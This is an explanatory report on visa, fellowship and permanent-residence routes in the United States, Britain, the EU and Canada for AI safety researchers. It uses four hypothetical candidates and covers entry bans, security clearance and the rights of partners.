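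A small charity might do better with the internship schemes. BUNAC or GTI sponsors the intern and the charity hosts them, so the charity doesn't need its own scheme. It could also ask a university to host the fellow.

All the UKRI schemes require at least the minimum wage and a role additional to the host's normal staff, a condition that suits a fellowship better than an ordinary job. According to the government's guide, *Government Authorised Exchange visa (Temporary Work)*, most applicants abroad get a decision within three weeks. They usually have to show savings of £1,270, and the fee was £340 in May 2026. People who apply from abroad for six months or less, such as three-month fellows, generally don't pay the health surcharge.

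The visa doesn't lead to settlement, and its holder can't take a permanent job while on it. If a London lab makes a fellow an offer, the fellow can usually switch to a Skilled Worker visa without leaving Britain, as long as the lab is a licensed sponsor and the job meets the salary rules. Britain has no equivalent of the American two-year rule.

### Hosting agreements in the EU and research stays in Canada

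The EU's 2016 directive on students and researchers suits fellowships better than most national work permits do. A researcher signs a hosting agreement with a research organisation, which describes the research, its dates, the researcher's working conditions and the legal relationship between the two. That relationship doesn't have to be employment, so someone with a stipend can qualify if the stipend is enough to live on under the host country's rules.

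The researcher must have a doctorate or a degree that gives access to doctoral programmes, which in much of Europe means a master's. National authorities have 90 days to decide, or 60 if they have approved the host in advance, and some accept only hosts on an approved list. A new safety nonprofit should therefore ask about its approval status before it selects fellows.

Once admitted, a researcher can spend up to 180 days in any 360-day period at a research organisation in a second participating country, although that country may require notice. Denmark and Ireland don't take part. A fellow based in Prague could, for example, spend a few months with a mentor in Paris without applying again.

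The directive also covers trainees, a route that may be more useful to people early in their careers. A trainee needs an agreement with a host and must either be studying for a degree or have received one in the past two years. The first permit can last up to six months. The training has to match the degree in subject and level, and member states may ask for evidence that the trainee won't replace an employee.

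Canada lets some researchers work without a permit for up to 120 days, once in any 12 months. They must be taking part in a project at the invitation of a publicly funded university or an affiliated research institution. This is long enough for a 12-week fellowship at the University of Toronto, but an independent nonprofit can't host researchers this way. Someone with a six-month stipend would need a work permit for the whole stay.

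### What visitors may do

Many short programmes have relied on visitor permission because it is quick to get and doesn't need a sponsor. The rules depend on how each country defines work, and stipends are often borderline cases.

| | Usual longest visit | Permitted research activity | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90 days under the visa waiver, about six months on a B-1 visa | Independent research, seminars and conferences | Expenses, but no American salary |
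| United Kingdom | Six months | Research, conferences and academic exchanges, but no internships | Reasonable travel and living costs from British sources |
| Most EU countries | 90 days in any 180 | Conferences and meetings; national law decides the rest | Depends on national law |
| Canada | Six months | Conferences, meetings and study of up to six months | No Canadian wages |

In Canada, an activity counts as work if it earns wages or competes directly with Canadians in the labour market. A visitor who only reads papers and talks to colleagues is therefore not working, but one who maintains a nonprofit's software for free might be. In the UK, even an unpaid internship counts as work.

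MATS used to bring foreigners to Berkeley as visitors. For its winter 2026 programme, MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* directed them to the B-1 visa or the visa waiver, on the basis that MATS was a scientific seminar and independent research programme. A separate nonprofit paid the stipend. The programme lasted 82 days and the waiver allows 90, so people using it had only eight days to spare. The J-1 takes longer to arrange but suits these visitors much better, because it is meant for people who come to do funded research.

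Pivotal's fellows have probably taken more risk. Pivotal Research's *Entry & Visa Information* (2024) told them to enter Britain as visitors under the provision for academics, with or without a visa depending on nationality. This is a reasonable reading of the rules, since visiting researchers may do research and accept money for living costs. But a border officer could consider a mentored placement with a stipend of several thousand pounds, plus £2,000 towards accommodation, to be a paid internship. The guide warns that it isn't a legal document and may contain mistakes.

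Its advice on evidence is also confusing, because it recommends carrying return tickets and hotel bookings but lists both among the documents to avoid in visit applications. More importantly, about 70% of recent Pivotal fellows continued with extensions of up to six months. The nine-week fellowship plus a six-month extension is longer than a visitor can stay, so anyone who hopes for a full extension needs another kind of permission.

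A programme that uses visitor permission should at least get advice from an immigration lawyer and tell fellows about the risk. If an officer refuses a fellow entry, the programme loses one participant for a few months, but the fellow may have to disclose the refusal in visa applications for years.

### Researchers who live on a grant

Independent researchers have an even harder problem, since they may have no programme to support them. In 2023 a Canadian alignment researcher with independent funding was looking for somewhere to live for several years. The special permission available to Canadians in the United States would have required a job. The researcher could have lived in London for two years without one, but thought moving there was a gamble because they might then have to leave. Someone suggested finding a university that would support a visa while the grants continued.

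That suggestion works best in the United States and the EU. A university can sponsor a J-1 research scholar for up to five years, and Berkeley Lab accepts visitors who fund themselves or have outside funding. The researcher would have to work mainly on the agreed project, because the visa generally doesn't allow paid work for others. An outside grant can similarly fund a researcher under an EU hosting agreement, if a research organisation is willing to sign one.

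Britain is stricter. A researcher on an exchange visa can't be self-funded or live on savings, according to the University of Bristol's *Temporary Work*. UKRI allows money from the host, an overseas employer or a research funding body. A small foundation or a wealthy donor may not count as a funding body, so it is safer for the funder to pay the university, which then pays the researcher. A Global Talent visa would avoid the problem for anyone with a strong enough record.

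A grantee can also ask the funder to pay a nonprofit, which hires them and sponsors an ordinary work visa. The grantee would lose some independence, and the nonprofit would take on all the costs and duties of a sponsor. For many people it is simpler to stay where they are and work with colleagues online. The Canadian researcher was content to do that, perhaps in a city with a few others in the field.

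### Results for Bruno and Darya

Bruno's best chance in the United States is a J-1. If he graduated in the past year, or has a year of related experience in Brazil, he may qualify as an intern or trainee. Otherwise a sponsor would have to accept him as a scholar, which is possible but not easy with only one workshop paper. The six months his stipend covers would just fit the limit for short-term scholars. He can't use CPT or OPT because he didn't study in the United States, and a B-1 visa would be a poor choice for a six-month funded placement.

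In Britain he needs a host that belongs to an exchange scheme. His degree from an unranked university doesn't affect this visa, but he must be paid at least the minimum wage. That comes to about £13,200 for 40 hours a week over 26 weeks, so a six-month stipend of £12,000 would be too low. He may also have to pay the health surcharge, because the visa can allow an extra two weeks at each end, which would take his stay past six months. Brazilians can visit Britain without a visa, so he could more easily attend a short seminar or conference.

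An EU trainee permit would suit his six months if his degree is less than two years old. If it is older, he probably needs a master's to use the researcher permit. Canada's 120-day exemption is too short for him. Anthropic's fellowship is open to him only if he first finds work authorisation himself. MATS could support a J-1 for Berkeley if it selected him.

Darya has a simpler option, the post-graduation work permit, which she can apply for when she finishes her doctorate in Canada. It normally lasts three years for someone with her degree and lets her work for almost any employer. She has 180 days to apply after the university confirms she has completed the programme. With the permit, she can accept her salaried post without a labour market assessment if the post is in Canada. The permit would also meet the work authorisation requirement for Anthropic's fellowship, which in 2025 allowed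 fellows to work remotely from Ontario or British Columbia.

If her offer is in the United States, she can't use OPT on the basis of her Canadian doctorate. She would need a J-1 or a work visa, and her Iranian nationality creates separate obstacles to both. In Britain, exchange visas are open to all foreign nationals except Irish citizens, who don't need one, according to the University of Cambridge. She could use one for a research visit but not for a permanent post. For a salaried post in London, she could use the High Potential Individual visa if her university is on the Home Office's list. In the EU, her doctorate qualifies her for a researcher permit once a research organisation signs a hosting agreement, and she would have at least nine months to look for another job after the research ends.

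## Permanent residence and the rights of partners

The permits described so far all come with a deadline, though some deadlines are generous, such as the nine months Darya would have to look for another job in the EU. Permanent residence removes the deadline. A permanent resident can work for almost any employer, resign without finding a new sponsor, live on savings or a grant, or start an organisation before it can afford to pay anyone.

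This freedom matters in AI safety because the work can involve criticising the companies that pay for much of it. An engineer with a green card who resigns over an unsafe model keeps the right to stay and doesn't face the H-1B's 60-day limit. Independent researchers gain even more, because temporary visas suit them badly.

Permanent residents can lose their status through long absences. British settlement normally lapses after two years abroad, Canada requires two years' residence in every five, and a green-card holder who moves abroad for more than a year may lose the card. A researcher therefore can't easily keep permanent residence in both the United Kingdom and the United States.

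### American green cards for researchers

An American employer sponsoring a worker for a green card usually has to show first that no suitable American worker is available, which often takes more than a year. The EB-1A and the national interest waiver let researchers skip this step and apply for themselves without a job offer.

The EB-1A is for people with extraordinary ability. Applicants normally have to meet three of ten criteria, which are the O-1A's eight plus two for artists, and then pass the same final judgement. Infobae's *La “visa Einstein” de Estados Unidos ya rechaza más solicitudes* (2026) notes that an earlier O-1 approval may help but doesn't guarantee approval.

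IBTimes UK's *Rejections Surge for Melania Trump's 'Einstein Visa' Category* reports that the approval rate fell from 75% near the end of the Biden presidency to 32% by mid-2026. About 5,200 people were approved in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, down from almost 8,900 in the same months of fiscal 2024. A lawyer in Memphis described the refusal of a technology entrepreneur who had raised more than $60 million. Nobody has established whether officials were told to be stricter, and weaker petitions may explain part of the fall.

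The national interest waiver belongs to the EB-2 category, for people with an advanced degree or exceptional ability. Under a 2016 decision called *Matter of Dhanasar*, applicants must show that

- their proposed work has substantial merit and national importance,
- they are well placed to advance it, and
- the country would benefit, on balance, from waiving the usual job offer and labour-market test.

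A safety researcher has a good argument for national importance because the US government tests AI models for security risks. The second condition is harder for newcomers to meet, since they may have neither a record nor secure funding. Figures in Financial Express' *US employment-based Green Card data reveals India's lead, 13,923 approvals in Q3* imply that USCIS received about 13,800 waiver petitions in April to June 2026 and approved about 3,800. Many petitions were still pending, so these figures don't give an approval rate, but they suggest a growing backlog.

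The EB-1B, for outstanding professors and researchers, may be a better choice for someone with a research job. The employer files the petition and, outside a university, must have at least three full-time researchers and documented achievements. An established nonprofit like METR could probably qualify, but a two-person start-up couldn't. The applicant needs three years' research or teaching experience and international recognition. In the quarter, USCIS received 449 EB-1B petitions for people born in India and approved 463, some of which must have been filed earlier. It received 1,871 EB-1A petitions for the same group and approved 400.

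### The queue by country of birth

An approved petition only gives the applicant a place in a queue. The law provides at least 140,000 employment green cards a year, some of which go to workers' partners and children. It also limits each country to 7% of the combined family and employment total, or 25,620 a year, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos advierte que algunas visas de inmigrante podrían agotarse* (2026).

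An applicant's priority date sets their place in the green card queue. It is usually the day the government received the petition or, if the employer had to test the labour market, the day the employer applied for labour certification. The State Department's monthly Visa Bulletin publishes cut-off dates, and applicants can get a green card only if their priority date is earlier. NoticeWatch's *Visa Bulletin priority dates* (2026) gives the November cut-offs below, and Business Standard's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (2026) confirms that they did not change in December. The figures in brackets show how long ago each date was.

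| Category | Born in India | Born in China | Born in most other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-1 | 1 Feb 2023 (3 years 10 months) | 1 Aug 2023 (3 years 4 months) | No queue |
| EB-2, including the waiver | 1 Nov 2013 (13 years 1 month) | 1 Oct 2021 (5 years 2 months) | 1 Apr 2025 (1 year 8 months) |
| EB-3, skilled workers and graduates | 22 Jan 2014 (12 years 10 months) | 22 Jan 2022 (4 years 10 months) | 15 Jun 2024 (2 years 5 months) |

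These are the waits of people now reaching the front of the queue, and someone born in India who joins the EB-2 queue today will probably wait much longer than 13 years. USCIS approved 8,899 Indian EB-2 petitions in April to June 2026, including waivers. At that pace, nine months of approvals would exceed the 25,620 green cards that the country limit allows Indians in all categories in a year. The comparison is rough. Some petitions are for people already in the queue who have changed employer, and Indians can receive green cards that other countries leave unused, but partners and children also need green cards.

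The dates can also move backwards. UT Southwestern's *July 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026) records that no EB-2 green cards were available that month to people born in India, while most other countries had no EB-2 queue. By November most other countries had a queue again. The December bulletin warns that more dates may move back in 2027.

In 1965 Congress abolished quotas that favoured northern Europeans but kept their method of counting people by birthplace, so the queue still depends on country of birth. Applicants therefore can't reach a shorter queue by taking a second citizenship, and a Canadian citizen born in Mumbai waits in the Indian queue. The main exception lets applicants use their spouse's country of birth. If Asha married someone born in Brazil, she could leave the Indian queue.

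People can usually extend an H-1B beyond six years while they wait, for up to three years at a time once USCIS has approved the green-card petition, but they remain tied to a sponsor. The State Department also publishes "dates for filing", which USCIS is accepting in December. People already in the United States who meet them can submit the final application before it can be approved, and request a work permit that isn't tied to an employer. For Indians in EB-1, the filing date is 1 July 2024, seventeen months later than the date for final approval.

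### Britain's "earned settlement" plan

Most British work visas that lead to settlement currently do so after five years. Global Talent holders usually need three, although some people with "exceptional promise" in digital technology need five.

The UK government intends to double the standard wait for settlement to ten years. In *Earned settlement*, a statement to Parliament on 2 November 2026, the home secretary announced shorter and longer periods that depend mainly on earnings (Mahmood, 2026). Lewis Silkin's *Home Office Sets Out Revised Earned Settlement Framework* (2026) gives the detailed thresholds.

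| Planned wait | Main condition |
|---|---|
| 3 years | Earnings of £125,141 in three of the past four years, or membership of a "highest talent" group |
| 5 years | Earnings of £50,271 in three of the past five years, or certain health and education jobs |
| 10 years | Earnings of £12,571 in five of the past seven years |
| 20 years | An immigration breach as an adult, or recent use of certain public benefits |

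None of these waiting periods is in force. Richmond Chambers' *Earned Settlement* (2026) confirmed on 1 December that the government had published a policy but not the Immigration Rules needed to implement it. The government expects to introduce those rules from December and bring them into effect during 2027. A separate rule has already been made that raises the English requirement for settlement to upper-intermediate level for applications from 26 March 2027, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). New Skilled Workers already have to meet that standard, so the change mainly affects people who arrived earlier.

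Most people already in Britain won't get general protection from the longer waits for settlement, according to Withers' *New Plans For Earned Settlement Could Radically Change The Value (And Cost)* (2026). Someone who came in 2023 and expected to settle in 2028 could have to wait until 2033. In *Earned Settlement* (2026), a letter of 3 December, the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee asks the home secretary for a timetable and an estimate of the costs to migrants and their families.

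The plan would favour AI companies over charities. A senior engineer at a company could settle after three years, while a charity researcher on £45,000 would need ten. Raising the researcher's salary to £50,271 for three years would cost the charity £15,813 before payroll taxes and allow the researcher to settle in five years. Without the raise, the second five years would cost at least £7,575 in health surcharge and skills charge at current rates, plus another visa fee. Research jobs are often exempt from the skills charge, which makes up £2,400 of that total. The raise is more expensive, but it would end the researcher's dependence on a sponsor five years earlier. Employers would be safer paying somewhat above the threshold, because the government hasn't said whether it will count gross or taxable earnings.

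Global Talent visa holders can't yet be sure that their wait for settlement will be three years. Macfarlanes' *Earned Settlement* (2026) lists them in the three-year group, but Lewis Silkin warns that the government hasn't decided who belongs to the "highest talent" group. The government was waiting for advice from the Migration Advisory Committee, its independent adviser, which reported on 17 November. Lewis Silkin's *Migration Advisory Committee Makes Recommendations On The Future Of The Global Talent* (2026) says the committee thought the visa largely worked but was concerned about low earners. The committee estimated that 14% to 28% of people who received the visa in 2022/23 earned less than £22,300 in their second year.

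The earnings test could be a particular problem for independent researchers. Under the plan, everyone needs a minimum contribution, normally shown through earnings, and Mahmood also mentioned three years of national insurance payments. A private grant might not count as earnings, so a researcher could be completely free to work on a Global Talent visa and still not qualify for settlement.

The 20-year penalty would apply to people who work in breach of their visa conditions, which gives fellowship programmes another reason to avoid visitor permission. If officials decided that a funded nine-week placement had been an internship, the former fellow might have to spend an extra decade on temporary visas.

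### The EU and Germany

Non-EU citizens can apply for EU long-term resident status after living legally and continuously in one member state for five years. They need a stable income and health insurance, and states may add language or integration tests. The status makes it easier to move to another member state, although the new state can still impose conditions.

Blue Card holders can count years in several member states toward the five required for permanent residence, provided they spend the last two in the state where they apply. They can also spend up to 12 months at a time, and 18 months in total, outside the EU without interrupting the five years. A researcher could therefore work in Prague for three years and then in Berlin for two, with a few months at a Californian lab.

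Germany's national settlement permit is much quicker to get. A Blue Card holder can get it after 27 months with basic German, or 21 months with intermediate German. Other skilled workers and researchers normally need three years. The permit gives a right to live only in Germany. Applicants generally must have paid pension contributions for the whole qualifying period, so someone on a stipend that isn't employment may make no progress towards it.

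Researchers who earn enough for Germany's Blue Card don't have to wait longer for permanent residence if their salaries are modest. A charity researcher in Berlin on €46,000 can qualify in 21 months if the job is in a shortage occupation. A researcher on a similar salary in London would need ten years under the British plan.

### Canada's points system

Canada selects many skilled immigrants through Express Entry. Candidates join a pool, receive points for age, education, language and work, and can apply for permanent residence if the government invites them. The law doesn't set a separate queue for each country of birth. Express Entry isn't open to people who plan to settle in Quebec, for example to work at LawZero.

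Suppose Asha is single, under 30 and speaks excellent English, and has worked in Toronto for a year. On the points table in use in early 2026, she gets 110 points for age, 150 for her doctorate, 136 for English, 40 for Canadian work and 50 for combining a degree with strong English:

110 + 150 + 136 + 40 + 50 = 486.

Asha's papers earn her no points, and neither does her job offer, because Canada removed points for job offers in March 2025. The minimum score in draws for people with Canadian work experience was between 515 and 547 in 2025 and around 510 in early 2026. Asha would have narrowly missed all of them. Two more years of Canadian work would add 24 points, but she would start to lose points for age when she turned 30.

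A provincial nomination adds 600 points and would practically guarantee an invitation. Good French would also help, since a draw for French speakers in March 2025 invited candidates with scores as low as 379. Other draws favour particular occupations. In February 2025 the government removed software engineers and data scientists from the list for science and technology draws. The last such draw before that change, in April 2024, had a cutoff of 491. A category announced in 2026 for researchers with Canadian experience seems to be aimed at university staff, so it may not help people at independent nonprofits.

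Canada's immigration plan of November 2025 set a target of 380,000 new permanent residents a year from 2026 to 2028, down from 395,000 in 2025. The government revises these targets every autumn. The budget that month also promised a faster path for H-1B holders, but didn't say who would qualify or when. An earlier offer to H-1B holders, in July 2023, gave them work permits for up to three years, not permanent residence, and reached its limit of 10,000 applications within two days. Resigning from an American job because of the new promise alone would therefore be risky.

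### Whether partners can work

A researcher may turn down a job if their partner can't work. This is a much bigger problem in the United States than elsewhere.

An H-1B holder's spouse generally can't work until USCIS has approved the holder's green-card petition, or the holder has extended the visa beyond six years on the basis of a pending green-card case. An O-1A holder's spouse can't work on a dependent visa. A J-1 holder's spouse can apply for a work permit. The O-1A avoids the H-1B lottery but may cost a couple one salary, so couples should compare spouses' work rights as well as the odds of getting each visa.

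Couples who have reached the final green-card application can both request work permits, but these are being refused more often. Financial Express' *35,767 Green Card applicants' work permits denied* reports that about 44% of decisions in April to June 2026 were refusals, up from about 25% in the previous six months. Once a couple has green cards, both can work.

In Britain, partners of Skilled Worker and Global Talent holders can take almost any job from the day they arrive. They pay the same visa fee and health surcharge as the main applicant. Under the new plan, a partner would have to complete their own qualifying period (Farrer & Co, *Earned Settlement*, 2026), so someone who arrives two years after the main applicant might settle two years later. The couple could pool their earnings to meet the minimum contribution, which would help if one of them is looking after children.

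Partners of EU Blue Card holders can take a job or become self-employed. In Canada, since January 2025, most researchers' partners have been able to get an open work permit only if the researcher has a suitably skilled job and at least 16 months left on their own permit, so a six-month placement is too short. Partners of doctoral students also qualify.

The American system recognises only married couples for these dependent visas. Britain and Canada also accept established unmarried partners, and EU states make their own rules.

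### Earliest dates for the four researchers

The estimates below assume that each researcher starts a suitable job in January 2027 where the rules allow it, that the British plan takes effect as announced, and that the American queues stay the same length.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Germany | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | About 2031 through EB-1; after 2040 through EB-2 | 2030 with Global Talent; 2032 or 2037 as a Skilled Worker | Late 2028 | Late 2028 with a provincial nomination |
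| Bruno | No realistic date | No realistic date | No realistic date | No realistic date |
| Clara | About 2030 | 2030, 2032 or 2037, depending on salary | Already has the right to stay | Late 2028 with a provincial nomination |
| Darya | No realistic date while restrictions on Iranians last | 2030 with Global Talent; 2032 or 2037 as a Skilled Worker | Late 2028 | Late 2028 |

When Asha gets permanent residence in the United States depends on her winning an EB-1 petition soon, which is far from certain with five papers. Her best plan may be to ask an established employer to file an EB-1B petition once she has the experience, with a national interest waiver as a slow backup. She could get permanent residence in Germany at least two years earlier if she learned intermediate German.

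Bruno's stipend doesn't lead to permanent residence anywhere. It is too short for Canada's one-year work requirement, and his British exchange visa and German trainee permit don't lead to settlement by themselves. He would need a job or a doctorate afterwards.

An American employer can sponsor Clara for a green card even if she doesn't have an H-1B. If she lost the H-1B lottery, she could wait for the green card in Germany, provided the employer kept the job open. She should qualify for EB-2 in a suitable job if she has a degree and at least five years of increasingly responsible work after it. Otherwise, if she has no degree, she would probably use EB-3, where the queue is about nine months longer.

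Darya is in the best position in Canada because she would get 30 extra points for her Canadian doctorate. If she is under 30, single and fluent in English, she would have 516 points after a year's work, just above the early 2026 cut-offs. In Britain, time on a High Potential Individual visa wouldn't count towards settlement, so using all three years could delay settlement from 2032 to 2035.

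## How nationality, speech and past work affect admission

The United States currently refuses visas to almost all Iranians, whatever their field or employer, so if Asha and Darya applied for the same post at METR with equally good records, METR could bring only Asha to California. Citizenship can also help. Clara needs no permit in most of Europe because she is German, and a Canadian or Australian engineer can avoid the H-1B lottery. A person's past work and public statements can matter too, at least in the United States, where the government has tried to keep out people who worked on online safety.

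### Free movement, Brexit and the Irish exception

Free movement covers the 27 EU states, and related agreements extend much the same right to Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. It covered Britain until 31 December 2020. The British government ended it to control the number of arrivals and select Europeans by skill and salary, as it already did with most other foreigners. EU citizens who lived in Britain by the end of 2020 could keep their rights if they registered, in most cases by 30 June 2021. A German researcher who moved to London in 2019 and registered can still change jobs freely, but one who stayed in Germany would need a London employer to sponsor her.

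British citizens lost the same right in the EU. A British engineer with a job offer in Berlin is now a third-country national and needs a Blue Card or another permit, as Asha does.

Britain and Ireland kept a separate arrangement, the Common Travel Area, which dates from the 1920s. British and Irish citizens can live and work in either country without permission. Only citizens have this right, so although Clara could move to Dublin under EU law, living there wouldn't let her take a job in London. An Irish researcher can work in both London and Paris. Ireland is also the only EU country where an employer can generally hire both British and EU citizens without sponsoring them.

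### Visas for Canadians, Mexicans and Australians

TN status, created under the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico, lets Canadian and Mexican citizens work in the United States in about 60 listed professions. It lasts up to three years at a time, with no annual cap on admissions and no set limit on renewals. Canadians can apply at the border with a letter from the employer and proof of qualifications, and often get an answer the same day. Mexicans first need a visa from a consulate.

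The TN list of professions is decades old and has no entry for machine-learning researchers, so they usually have to apply as engineers, mathematicians or computer systems analysts. An officer may refuse someone whose degree or duties don't match. Applicants must also intend to stay only temporarily, which can cause problems once they apply for a green card. Permanent residents of Canada can't use the TN, so Darya's years there don't qualify her for it.

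Congress created the E-3 visa for Australians in 2005, after a trade agreement with Australia. The job must meet the same specialty-occupation test as an H-1B job, but Australians have their own limit of 10,500 visas a year, which they don't normally reach. The visa lasts two years, the holder can keep renewing it, and the holder's spouse can work. Citizens of Chile and Singapore have a similar visa, the H-1B1.

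Neither the H-1B lottery nor the disputed $100,000 payment applies to the TN or E-3. If Clara were Australian and had a relevant degree, Anthropic could hire her at any time of year. As a German, she has to be selected in the lottery because Germany has no equivalent agreement with the United States.

### Youth-mobility schemes

Some countries let young foreigners live and work for a year or two without a sponsor. Governments usually describe these schemes as cultural exchange, but they suit AI safety fellowships because participants can take almost any job or placement.

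| Scheme | Who can apply | Usual age limit | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Youth Mobility Scheme | Citizens of Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and several other places | 30 or 35, depending on nationality | 2 years, or 3 for some |
| UK India Young Professionals Scheme | Indian graduates who win a place in a ballot | 30 | 2 years |
| International Experience Canada | Citizens of more than 30 countries, including Germany and the UK | 30 or 35, depending on nationality | 1 to 2 years for most |

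Asha could enter the Indian ballot if she is 30 or younger, though it has only about 3,000 places a year. Clara could try the Canadian scheme until she turns 36. Britain and the EU agreed in May 2025 to work towards a scheme for young Europeans, but Clara, who has worked for eight years, may be too old for it. Brazil and Iran are in none of the three schemes.

### The American entry ban

Four American measures single people out by nationality or country of birth, and courts have struck down two of them.

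| Measure | Whom it affects | Start | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proclamation 10998, the entry ban | Citizens of 39 countries, 19 of them fully barred | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| Pause on immigrant visas | Citizens of 75 countries, including Iran and Brazil | January 2026 | A court struck it down in August 2026 |
| Holds on applications inside the US | People born in, or citizens of, the 39 countries | December 2025 | A court struck them down in June 2026; the government has appealed |
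| Proclamation 10043 | Some Chinese graduate students and researchers | June 2020 | In force |

The entry ban stops Darya. Columbia University's *Presidential Proclamation Expands List of Countries Subject to Travel Bans* (2025) lists Iran among the 19 countries whose citizens can't enter at all unless an exception applies. Legit.ng's *Ahead of 2027, Full List of 19 Countries Whose Citizens Are Banned* gives the same list as still current. She therefore can't get an H-1B, O-1A or J-1 visa, even if her employer is exempt from the H-1B lottery.

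The ban applies to people who were outside the United States without a valid visa on 1 January 2026, according to UC Berkeley's *Hold and Review of USCIS Benefit Applications*. An Iranian who already had a visa could still use it. The U.S. State Department's *Suspension of Visa Issuance to Foreign Nationals* also exempts green-card holders and people with a second nationality who apply on a passport from a country outside the ban. Officials can make exceptions in the national interest. An AI company could request one for an outstanding candidate, but employers cannot rely on getting one.

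The other 20 countries, including Nigeria, face a partial ban. It covers immigrant, visitor, student and exchange visitor visas, but not the H-1B or O-1A. An established Nigerian researcher can therefore still get an O-1A, while a new graduate can't get the J-1 that MATS supports for a Berkeley fellowship, even though the J-1 is usually easier to get.

The administration says it needs the ban for national security. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*, President Trump said some of the countries had deficient screening, which could lead to security risks or overstayed visas. He criticised others for refusing to take back people the United States deports. The December 2025 expansion followed the shooting of two National Guard members in Washington. Prosecutors charged an Afghan immigrant with the shooting.

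Partnership on AI argued in 2019 that governments should refuse skilled applicants only on specific and credible evidence of a threat, fraud or trafficking, and never on nationality alone. The administration's best reply is that American officials can't vet people whose home governments keep poor records or won't share them. But the ban applies regardless of where a person has been living. The reply is weak in Darya's case because she has lived in Canada for years, and Canadian police, her university and her supervisor could all vouch for her.

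The number of refusals also understates the effect of such rules. One of Partnership on AI's member organisations worried that researchers from the Middle East were already declining to take part in American conferences because they expected to be refused.

### The visa pause and the frozen applications

In January 2026 the State Department stopped issuing immigrant visas, which lead directly to a green card, to citizens of 75 countries. It said they were likely to rely on public benefits. The pause did not cover temporary work visas. Judge Jeannette Vargas struck down the pause on 21 August, ruling that the law requires consular officers to assess each applicant, according to The Korea Times' *Federal judge strikes down Trump-era visa ban affecting 75 countries* (2026). Five of the plaintiffs were abroad and had filed employment-based petitions. The State Department then described the pause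 on its website as no longer in effect. The ruling removed an obstacle for Brazilians like Bruno, but the entry ban still prevents Darya from getting an immigrant visa.

From December 2025, USCIS stopped deciding most applications from people who were born in the countries under the entry ban or held their citizenship. The freeze affected people already in the United States who were seeking green cards, changes of status or the work permits that students use after graduation. A decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire describes the case of an employee of the technology company Amphenol. He applied in October 2025 to extend his work permit and paid for premium processing. A month later, he applied for a green card on the basis of an approved petition. USCIS left all the applications undecided.

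The birthplace test also applied to people who were exempt from the entry ban. A Canadian citizen born in Tehran could enter the United States on a Canadian passport, but USCIS would then have frozen any application to extend or change their status.

On 5 June 2026 Judge John McConnell of the federal court in Rhode Island struck down the freeze nationwide. He held that USCIS had no power to impose it, had skipped public consultation and had used national security as a pretext, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Federal Court Melts USCIS Freeze On Adjudication Of Immigration Benefits* (2026). In *Court Order on Hold Policies* (2026), USCIS said it strongly disagreed but would comply pending further review. The judge soon paused his ruling while the government appealed, according to Wolfsdorf's *DORCAS on Appeal* (2026).

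On 14 August, the First Circuit's order in *Dorcas International Institute of Rhode Island v. USCIS* (2026) let USCIS keep re-examining approvals it had already given to people from the listed countries who arrived on or after 20 January 2021. The court refused the government's other requests, so most of McConnell's ruling stands during the appeal. Later that month, a judge in California ordered the government to process frozen applications for a class of people, according to *Judge Orders Action On Frozen Immigration Applications* (Eakin, 2026). An Iranian researcher already working in Berkeley can therefore expect decisions again, but USCIS may reopen an old approval. Travelling abroad is also risky, because the entry ban could stop them getting a new visa to return.

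### Clearance for sensitive research

Some rules combine nationality with the subject of a person's research. President Trump signed Proclamation 10043 on 29 May 2020, and President Biden kept it. It bars Chinese citizens from entering the United States on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research if they have studied at, worked for or received money from a Chinese institution that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian science for military purposes. The government argues that China's military could use students to acquire sensitive technology.

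The State Department has never published a full list of the institutions, so applicants may not know that their university is on it until a consulate refuses them. The proclamation doesn't cover undergraduates, green-card holders or people with work visas such as the H-1B. A Chinese graduate of a university with military links might be unable to spend three months in Berkeley as a fellow on a J-1, but able to take a permanent job there. This seems odd as a security measure, since the employee would have much longer to learn anything sensitive.

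Under Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), the Foreign Office checks students and researchers before they apply for a visa, to keep knowledge of weapons of mass destruction and advanced military technology from people who might misuse it. The scheme originally covered only students but has included researchers since May 2021. It applies to doctorate-level research in many subjects, including much of computing. Clearance is free but can take six weeks or more, and applicants need it before applying for a Skilled Worker or Government Authorised Exchange visa.

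Citizens of the EU, the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and a few other countries are exempt from ATAS. Clara doesn't need it, but Asha, Bruno and Darya may need clearance for the same research post. The Global Talent and High Potential Individual visas generally don't require clearance. A London charity hiring an Iranian or Indian researcher on a Skilled Worker visa should add at least six weeks to its timetable. It should also describe the project precisely, because the clearance covers only that research.

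Canada has no equivalent of ATAS, but officers can refuse individuals on security grounds. In *Li v. Canada* (2023) the Federal Court upheld the refusal of a study permit to a Chinese engineer who planned a doctorate at the University of Waterloo. The officer thought that the Chinese government might press him to pass on what he learned. The court accepted a broad definition of espionage that can cover someone with no past involvement in spying. Security checks can also delay applications for months, and applicants often can't find out why.

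The EU has no common list of barred nationalities for researchers. In 2012, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled against restrictions that had kept Iranians out of certain nuclear courses and facilities, because the government hadn't justified singling out one nationality. France screens everyone who wants to work in certain protected laboratories, including French citizens. Clara needs no work permit in Paris, but a protected laboratory would still have to wait for the ministry to clear her.

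### Social media and the "censorship" policy

American consular officers also look at what applicants have written. Since June 2025, applicants for student and exchange visas have had to make their social-media profiles public, and in December 2025 the State Department extended this requirement to H-1B applicants and accompanying family members. The department says it wants to identify people who are a security risk or otherwise ineligible. The requirement is still in force.

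A separate policy targets certain kinds of work. In May 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced visa restrictions on foreigners "complicit in censoring Americans". In a cable of 2 December 2025, the State Department then told officers to check the CVs or LinkedIn profiles of H-1B applicants for work in areas such as misinformation, content moderation, fact-checking, compliance and online safety, according to Pamuk's report for Reuters.

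Under the cable, a job in online safety was a reason to investigate an applicant but didn't automatically lead to refusal. An officer needed evidence that the applicant had been "responsible for, or complicit in, censorship or attempted censorship of protected expression" within the United States, and then "should pursue a finding that the applicant is ineligible" (Michigan Public, 2025). Ars Technica's *Judge* (2026) similarly notes that the policy as a whole, on its face, authorises investigations but doesn't require anyone to lose a visa.

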